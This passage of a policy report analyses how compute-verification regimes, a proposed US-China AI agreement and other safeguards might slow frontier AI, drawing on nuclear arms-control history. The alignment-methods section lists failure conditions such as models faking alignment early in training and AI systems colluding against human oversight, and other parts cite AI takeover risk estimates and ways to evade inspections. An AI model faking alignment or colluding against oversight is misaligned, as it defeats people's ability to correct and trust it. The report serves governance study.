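The draft also has weaknesses, which Scher and colleagues discuss. A country that left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories could delay superintelligence by a decade or more, but would also end useful applications. The limits on training would work less well if future AI needed much less computing power. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

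The two groups disagree most about using AI to solve alignment, the purpose of Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s. Scher and colleagues think this might work for a very cautious developer, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He hopes that attempting it would produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development altogether.

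### Telling training from ordinary use

Both agreements need inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists other claims that inspectors might want to verify, including what safety tests a developer has carried out and how much computing power it is using.

Inspectors can't simply read everything that passes through a data centre, because it includes customers' data and trade secrets. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a way around this:

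1. Network taps copy the data that moves between the chips.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the full record and gives the inspector only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. Later, the inspector picks some records at random, and the owner has to put them into a secure evaluation system with no outside connection.
4. The system repeats the calculations and gives the inspector an answer in an agreed format, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

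Because the owner doesn't know in advance which records the inspector will choose, a small sample can reveal a lot of cheating. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of catching the cheater, so verification doesn't require repeating most of the data centre's calculations. The two countries also don't need to develop a chip that both trust, because they can repeat calculations on different machines and compare the results.

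Another approach is to limit how much data each rack of chips can exchange with the others. Running a model mostly involves sending text, but training one involves sending huge updates to the weights. One update for a trillion-parameter model might be a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. However, researchers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model on groups of machines that exchanged heavily compressed updates only once every 30 steps. Nobody has shown how well this method would work for a frontier model spread across thousands of racks.

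### What engineers still have to solve

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He isn't a neutral observer, since he has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps another 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. For a data centre that costs $10 billion, that would be $10 million to $100 million. These sums are small compared with what companies spend on AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Several technical problems remain:

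- **Tapping the network.** Cankaya, in *Research Note*, points out that splitting an optical signal weakens it, so engineers need to find out whether they must amplify it again. They also have to handle data that travels over several fibres at once, and manufacturers have to produce enough fast taps in time.
- **Recognising training.** An owner could disguise the software or use a training method that inspectors have never seen.
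- **Clearing memory.** Inspectors could regularly wipe the chips' memory so that nobody could build up a new model in secret. In an early test this took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, though different hardware might cut the time to under an hour.
- **Protecting secrets.** The evaluation system must not leak anything beyond the agreed answer. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, could help. But in one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation itself, so inspectors could ask for proofs of only a tiny sample.
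- **Finding hidden chips.** No tap can help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

Protecting secrets matters for ordinary users too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, warns that governments would gain physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if companies deleted users' data for a much larger share of AI use. Sampling and zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much inspectors see, but a government could still break its privacy promises.

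Most of the items above are problems for engineers and computer scientists, though an auditor might label verification as diplomacy. MIRI's halt and Plan A's slowdown need much of the same equipment, so the work is useful under either plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification even though they aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They reason that governments need to prepare now if they want the option of a slowdown later.

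Some of the research has to wait for political decisions. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, some tools can check many rules while others can check only one. Amodo is developing such tools and needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

### Disagreements and false alarms

Even with perfect monitoring, the two countries could still disagree about how to respond to what they found. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn while people are using it. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and bargain, and eventually both countries agree to a ban.

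*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. It argues that countries usually sign agreements to limit how they settle disputes, and that neither the US nor China would want to put its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how they would handle a disagreement. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the current situation even if governments had to deal with each dispute as it arose.

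A simple default would help when the two governments disagree: the ceiling stays where it is until both agree to raise it. Disagreement would slow progress instead of letting the less cautious side decide. The two sides could still argue about whether a new technique exceeds the existing ceiling. Researchers can design and test better procedures, but the governments have to accept them.

The critic also doubts that the threat of destroying data centres would deter cheating the way nuclear weapons deter an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but evidence of a dangerous AI project might depend on a panel of experts who disagree. A country might also destroy its rival's data centres for a reason unrelated to cheating, such as believing that its own economy needed AI less than its rival's did.

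Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, also objects that somebody has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of cheating, and that people under pressure can explain evidence away. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who approve weak safety cases because they want the project to succeed. Algorism argues that relying on incentives rather than good character doesn't solve the problem, because incentives can discourage deliberate cheating but can't stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them.

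The problem is real, and Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake when they dismissed justified alerts about training environments. But Algorism's remedy, commitments to principles such as truthfulness and responsibility, is weak because an official can sign up to them and still explain the evidence away. Reducing false alarms would probably help more. If inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month and 1% of the checks give a false alarm, they will get 120 false alarms a year. If they also detect one real violation that year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and officials will soon learn to ignore the alarms. If research cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be about one false alarm a year, and nearly half of all alarms would be genuine. Officials would find these much harder to dismiss, especially if the two governments had agreed in advance that any alarm would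 trigger an inspection.

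## Political preconditions of a US-China agreement

Good inspection equipment won't slow AI down if the United States and China never sign an agreement, or if one of them later abandons it. A deal like Plan A has seven political preconditions, meaning facts about governments, voters or companies that must hold before the two countries can sign it, or for it to last:

1. Both governments see the danger.
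2. Neither expects to win the race outright.
3. Both find the division of the gains acceptable.
4. Each can make its own companies comply.
5. Each has enough support at home, which in the United States may mean two-thirds of the Senate.
6. The two sides have a procedure for settling disputes.
7. Later governments keep the deal.

The history of nuclear arms control offers evidence on most of these.

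| Proposal or agreement | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed June 1946 | Never adopted; the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Opened for signature 1968, in force 1970, extended indefinitely 1995 | Nearly every country joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| START treaties | START I signed 1991; New START in force February 2011 to February 2026 | Large cuts in deployed warheads; New START expired without a replacement treaty |
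| Iran nuclear deal | Agreed July 2015 | The United States withdrew in May 2018; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called it AI and promised "in November".

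According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announced channel had no start date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

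In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. He said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November, so that meeting may have served as the promised exchange.

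The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi had already agreed with President Biden that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

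None of these agreements limits AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. That is more encouraging, but still far from proposing a slowdown.

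### Seeing the danger

Both leaders acknowledge that AI is risky, but Plan A needs them to be worried enough to hold back their own companies for a decade. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior American security experts and found no consensus on what powerful AI would require of governments. A retired general described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought the problem was a lack of "visceral belief" more than a lack of information. If so, more research papers may not help much, though a frightening demonstration might.

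AI 2040 predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will take superintelligence more seriously once the stakes become clear. Friedman objects that this assumes disagreement comes from ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

The Baruch Plan failed even though both sides knew how destructive the atomic bomb was. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building its own bomb, so it had good reason to think it could catch up.

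### Expecting to win

The United States and China are in a similar position today. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips and wants American developers to keep their lead. If both men are right about what each government thinks, both governments see a reason to keep racing.

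Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. Countries might race because they think superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if it would, a rival about to lose would have a strong motive to attack first, and the winner might lose control of the system it had built.

A simple bargaining model shows how much this argument has to achieve. Let the total benefits of advanced AI be 1, and let r be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. The United States puts its own chance of winning at a, and China puts its own at b. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less than it expects to get from racing, so a deal is possible only if:

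(1 − r) × (a + b) ≤ 1

If both governments judged their chances of winning accurately, those chances would add up to 100%, and any risk of catastrophe would leave room for a deal. Suppose instead that the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks it has a 50% chance. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the United States will demand at least 72% of the benefits and China at least 45%, which add up to more than 100%. If both put the risk at 30%, the demands fall to 56% and 35%, leaving 9% to bargain over. In this example, there is room for a deal only if both put the risk above about 23%. The more optimistic the two governments are about winning, the higher this threshold becomes.

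### Sharing the gains

Even at a 30% risk, the United States in this example would refuse an equal split. Plan A comes close to an equal split because it would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Other concessions could narrow the gap between the two sides, and Friedman suggests relaxing export controls if China keeps its side of a bargain.

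In November, however, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump also said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he hadn't discussed it with his advisers, according to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Such a ban would rule out the American data centres that Plan A would put in Mongolia.

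The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a deal can last even when its terms are very unequal. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty required little of the countries that were already ahead, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Plan A would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves, which is much harder. The treaty may be a better model for later bringing in other countries that matter to the chip supply, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Friedman expects these four to bargain for their own interests.

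### Binding companies and winning votes

The American government would have to make private companies obey the deal. Its accord with six of them is voluntary, although they have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post expected the government to take over the AI companies, and doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership.

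The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private American chemical plants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make the owners admit them. An AI agreement could work the same way, but Congress would have to pass a similar law. China's government can direct companies more easily than the US government can, but Friedman thinks it would struggle more with independent audits, honest disclosure about military-linked work and outside limits on the Party's own power.

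If the president submits the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block it. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. A president can also seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or sign an agreement without asking Congress for approval. Obama took the last route with the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two fewer than they needed, so it survived without majority support in the Senate.

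Slowing AI down has some support in Congress. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, though this doesn't show that voters wanted a deal with China. Employees in the AI industry have also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Politicians find warnings from insiders harder to dismiss, but the employees' signatures can't commit their companies or supply votes in the Senate.

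### Disputes and successors

A treaty commission can settle disagreements about how to carry out the treaty, such as how to count a converted bomber, but it can't save the treaty when one side no longer wants to cooperate. New START had a commission of American and Russian officials and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

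The Iran deal is an even clearer warning that working verification can't make a new president support an agreement. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits, and the deal had a step-by-step procedure for complaints. Trump withdrew anyway because he thought the terms were bad, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

Senate approval might have made withdrawal politically harder, but it wouldn't have ruled it out. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it thirty years earlier. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. These would slow a successor hostile to the agreement and give the other country time to respond.

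In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports the remark and notes that the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Plan A would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 even if a president elected in 2028 signed it. A change of leader in China could endanger it too.

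Agreements can survive much larger upheavals when the successors want them. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations under the treaty in 1992, and it came into force in 1994.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An AI agreement is easier to reach than a nuclear one in one respect. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI systems more likely than not would under current conditions. He adds that a president could use superintelligence against domestic opponents, which gives Americans a reason to want limits even if they don't trust China. A government that accepts these arguments would have reasons to slow down even if its rival didn't.

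Most of the other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make an AI agreement harder. Warheads earn no money, so limiting them costs the economy very little, while limiting AI means giving up products that companies and voters want. Governments also owned the warheads they agreed to limit.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. New START took about 22 months from the decision to negotiate to its entry into force, even though the United States and Russia had decades of practice negotiating arms control. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 45-fold (2^5.5) in that time, and the systems covered by an agreement could be obsolete before negotiators finished it.

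AI could also change the military balance while an agreement is in force. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 this research would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the submarines a country relies on to deter a nuclear attack might no longer be able to hide. A government that had accepted the agreement in 2030 might then think its survival depended on leaving.

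### The chances of signing and survival

Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance. Timewell, a Japanese company, gives the same range in its summary of the scenario, and says the authors consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25 to 50%. Another account puts their range at 5 to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", and this looser definition may explain part of the gap. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Kokotajlo has already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

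Friedman also reports the authors' estimate that the agreement would have roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves a 52% chance of surviving intact. Taking 10% as a round figure for the chance of signing:

0.10 × 0.52 = 5.2%

Estimates for signing range from 3% to 20%. The 52% assumes that the countries have signed, so the two figures can be multiplied, which gives a result between 1.6% and 10.4%.

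Getting an agreement signed is a bigger obstacle than making it last. The chance of signing is only 10%, so perfect durability would at most double the chance of a lasting agreement, while raising the chance of signing to 30% would triple it.

The 5% isn't the chance that Plan A does any good. A deal that collapsed after eight years would still have provided eight years for safety research, although the countries might then race with far more computing power than before. It isn't the chance of a good outcome either, since Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens. Adjusting the 5% for that risk by simple multiplication could count some failures twice, because some of those catastrophes may begin with the deal collapsing.

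### Designing a deal before anyone wants it

Friedman mainly criticises AI 2040 for confusing a design with a feasible agreement. The scenario is meant to test a policy, but it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He would start with notifications, hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. Two of these steps resemble what Trump and Xi have discussed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Zvi's collection of reactions, found the whole scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start.

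Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Another of his reasons, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that voters can use a complete plan as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome. He now favors a more gradual approach than he once did, in which the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those regulations.

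A finished plan could matter most in a crisis, when governments may want to act within weeks. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts, with low confidence, that increasingly alarming incidents will bring governments roughly to the point of accepting something like Plan A. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of an incident that frightens both governments enough to negotiate. If they would then reach a deal 25% of the time with a plan ready and 10% of the time without one, preparation raises the overall chance of a deal from 3% to 7.5%. In that case, a plan could be worth preparing even though it would probably never be used.

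The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports both sides of this argument. American, Soviet and British diplomats had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and less than a year after the crisis they signed one. They could move quickly because much of the work was already done. But they had never agreed on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out.

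## What the cases share and where research can help

The five things AI safety plans need besides research all require preparation and a decision, as the 1963 test ban did, although different people make the decisions.

| Dependency | Who can make it hold | What research contributes | What remains when research is done | How outsiders can observe it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
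| Weight security | Developers, chip makers, governments | Encrypted processing, tamper-resistant chips, limits on outgoing data | Paying for it, vetting staff, accepting slower work | Audits and test attacks, though a real theft may stay secret | Years to build, one theft to lose |
| Willingness to pause | Executives and boards | Evidence of danger, reliable ways to stop a run | Stopping while rivals continue | Past pauses, changes to written policies | Overnight, in either direction |
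| Slack | The leader's executives, and rivals through their own pace | Faster safety work, slow tasks finished early | Spending the lead on safety | Gaps between released models, which miss unreleased ones | Months, or one rival's release |
| Enforcement | Legislators, regulators, courts | Tests, audit methods, incident detection | A clear mandate, staff, readiness to penalise | Investigations, orders, fines | Years for a new law, months for a case |
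| International agreement | Governments and legislatures | Inspection equipment, draft procedures | Signing, and staying in | Treaty texts, inspection results | Years to negotiate, one announcement to leave |

### Research components and decisions

Most of these dependencies have two parts, a research problem and a decision. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many of the research problems. It sorts them by what people need to do, such as verify a claim or secure a system, and by whether they concern data, computing power, models or systems already in use.

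One of the open problems is finding out where an exported chip has gone. A trusted server could send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after t seconds puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. A chip sold to a company in Singapore and smuggled to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, couldn't reply to a server in Singapore that quickly. Engineers still have to make the chip's identity hard to fake. After that, a government has to require these location checks and investigate chips that fail them.

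The catalogue covers weight security, enforcement and international agreements fairly well, with problems such as preventing model theft, giving outside auditors access to models, and checking what a data centre is computing. It hardly covers slack or the willingness to pause. Reuel and colleagues didn't make organisational processes a separate category because the challenges are mostly non-technical, but those processes determine whether a company stops a training run or spends its lead on safety. They write that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance.

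Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines the decisions in more detail. Its roughly 400 research questions include how to get different parties to support restrictions on AI, how to reduce racing between companies in one country, and what governments should do in an AI emergency. Barnett and Scher want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Even with perfect answers to every question, the world would still need the political will to build the switch and use it.

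*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) shows how one part of a safety plan can depend on both technical research and institutions. It describes a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts could refuse to let the project train a new model. Researchers would have to work out which capabilities should trigger a report or a pause, and Congress would have to give the board its authority.

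Good procedures can make a difference quickly once officials adopt them. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Governments often set up bodies to evaluate AI without deciding what should follow from the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had such bodies, but that the law attached almost no consequences to their findings. Better tests wouldn't fix this, but each jurisdiction could do so by passing its own law, without waiting for an international agreement. The study relied on documents, so it doesn't show whether the bodies have enough money or skilled staff to do their jobs.

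Waiting too long to decide can also make the research less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls built into chips are practical partly because few companies make advanced chips, and that this may not last. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring uncontrolled resources, finding those that already exist, and stopping controlled resources from escaping. All three get harder as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, because more people can afford to cheat. Governments may then have to restrict research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such restrictions, but acknowledges that publishing these methods could help people evade them.

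### Why the links fail together

A race makes all five dependencies harder to meet. Executives who fear losing their lead are less willing to do the slow work that strong security requires, stop a training run, or spend months on safety. Governments that want their own companies to win have less reason to enforce strict rules or sign an agreement. One failure can also cause others. Barnett and Scher point out that theft brings more competitors to the frontier, which intensifies the race and makes a coordinated pause harder.

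Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a race, and that each dependency holds with a probability of 80% without a race and 20% with one. Each then has a 50% chance of holding overall. If the five were independent, they would all hold only 3% of the time (0.5^5). With the race as a common cause, the figure is:

0.5 × 0.8^5 + 0.5 × 0.2^5 ≈ 16%

Correlation therefore helps a plan that needs all five, but it would hurt a plan that needed only one of them, because it would raise the chance of losing all five from 3% to 16%.

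In this example, the chance that all five dependencies hold is 16%. Making one of them certain would raise that to 21%, while halving the chance of a race would raise it to 25%. Work that makes a race less likely can therefore help more than making a single dependency certain, though it may be much harder.

A race doesn't always weaken security, since a government competing with a foreign rival might guard model weights better than a private company would. But better security can undermine other forms of restraint. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival states couldn't see their progress and interfere. A developer that could keep out even the strongest states would remove the threat of sabotage.

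### Shared failures among alignment methods

Technical safeguards can fail together too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. One condition is that developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", the cost in money or performance of making a system safe. The other six are technical:

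- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other against human oversight.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Checking a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Does the safety tax threaten its use? | Technical conditions that could defeat it |
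|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | No | 5 of 6 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | No | 6 of 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | No | 6 of 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | No | 2 of 6 |
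| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | Unclear | 5 of 6 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | Yes | 1 of 6, with another unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among AI helpers, then trains better helpers on the results | Yes | 3 of 6 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all fairly easy to add to current training methods. But they share five of the six technical weaknesses, so a developer that combines them gets much less protection than it might expect. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

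The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to cost more. Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification because they fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to. A race could therefore leave developers with safeguards that all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that political action is central to making developers more willing and able to pay for these methods.

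Research could also make better combinations of safety methods practical. Debate and representation engineering share only one technical weakness, the risk that good behaviour won't carry over to new situations. But nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two methods are compatible, so Dung and Mai recommend much more work on fitting debate into ordinary training.

Their analysis, which they call exploratory, relies on argument rather than experiments. Each weakness counts equally in the table, although early deception could be far worse than some of the others. The comparison leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch failures that all seven methods miss.

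### Trading one link for another

Some links can partly replace others. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "safety range", which runs up to the most capable AI that a developer knows how to build safely. Safety research extends this range, and restraint keeps the developer within it.

Suppose that the most capable model is m points below the top of the safety range. If capability grows by g points a month and the range by s points, the developer will leave the range after this many months:

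m ÷ (g − s)

With a margin of 12 points, capability growth of 3 points a month and safety growth of 1, the developer has six months before it must pause. Doubling the pace of safety research to 2 points a month would give it twelve months, and so would a treaty that slowed capability growth to 2. If safety research kept up with capability, the developer would never have to pause.

However, a treaty isn't worth much if nobody uses the extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and catastrophes that would happen during a delay. He puts ordinary deaths at about 0.75% of the population a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, he estimates that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it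 cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. But the case for waiting would weaken if alignment research stalled, or if the agreement banned the experiments that research needed.

Alignment methods that sacrifice little performance can reduce the need for pauses and regulation. *Alignment tax* argues that if aligning a system sacrificed no performance, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes making developers willing to accept a loss of performance from reducing that loss. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly distinguishes persuading a developer to sacrifice more from getting more safety for the same sacrifice.

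Suppose a safeguard reduces a model's performance by 30%, but the developer will accept a loss of only 10%. Researchers could reduce the loss to 10%, or a regulator could make the developer accept the full 30%. Alternatively, researchers could reduce the loss to 20% and a regulator could make the developer accept that.

Other parts of a safety plan are much harder to replace. Making alignment easier can't make up for weak security, since thieves can retrain a stolen model. Neither research nor restraint helps much if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave full of toxic slime. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, and restraint is the ability to stand still, but the explorers also need a way to assess danger, which is the flashlight that shows them where the slime is.

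### Casper's case for institutions

Stephen Casper, one of Reuel's co-authors, thinks the AI safety community puts too much weight on alignment. In his view, safety is an institutional challenge that will never end. Powerful technologies spread, and some of the people who get advanced AI will be reckless or malicious. An aligned system does what its operator wants, so alignment is enough for safety only if operators are reliably responsible and the interactions among many people and systems don't cause a catastrophe.

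Casper's strongest example is nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved the problem of making it do what its users want, since power plants reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities. The world is still in danger of nuclear war because of political institutions. He thinks that people following the best safety practices of their time are similarly unlikely to start an AI catastrophe. Better alignment could even increase the danger by speeding up AI development and making models more useful to people who want to cause harm.

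Casper wants the community to focus on building governments' capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He also argues that AI companies benefit when people treat safety as a technical problem, because this framing directs fear at AI instead of at the companies.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% in the plan with the most political will to 75% in the one with almost no dedicated effort. If these guesses are roughly right, political will greatly affects the risk. But that doesn't mean technical work matters less, since greater political will would also fund more of it. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on the plans with less political support, where a company's staff and leaders matter most.

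### The case for technical success

Casper's critics mostly accept that institutions matter. One of them, who works on technical alignment, argues that humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both invent adequate safety practices and get developers to follow them. The critic draws a comparison with research on dangerous viruses, where inventing laboratories with the highest level of protection was not a waste even though some laboratories still use inadequate precautions. It makes sense for some people to make those precautions cheaper and easier to use while others campaign for their adoption.

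Casper agrees that such precautions are worth having but says frontier developers give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves. He also thinks current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, while the critic expects alignment to become much harder as AI changes. This disagreement matters more than the one about institutions, because the nuclear comparison assumes that the technology does what its users want. If future AI might pursue its own aims, even responsible operators would need technical solutions that may not exist yet.

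Current practice gives some support to the argument about cheap methods. Dung and Mai note that developers routinely train models with human feedback, which makes the models more helpful and less likely to insult people. No regulator had to force them. But this method appeals to developers because it also improves the product. They may be slower to adopt a safeguard that customers never notice, and even a free safeguard won't stop someone who wants a model to cause harm.

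Another critic goes further, arguing that aligned AI would make many of today's institutional problems obsolete because smarter people and systems could solve most coordination problems. On this view, the institutional challenge lasts a few decades at most. Casper worries that such reasoning could justify letting a small group take over, though the critic says the argument doesn't depend on such a takeover. AI could help negotiators draft agreements and help inspectors check them. But Carlsmith calls restraint an especially political problem, and expects it to be harder to solve with large amounts of AI labour than alignment is.

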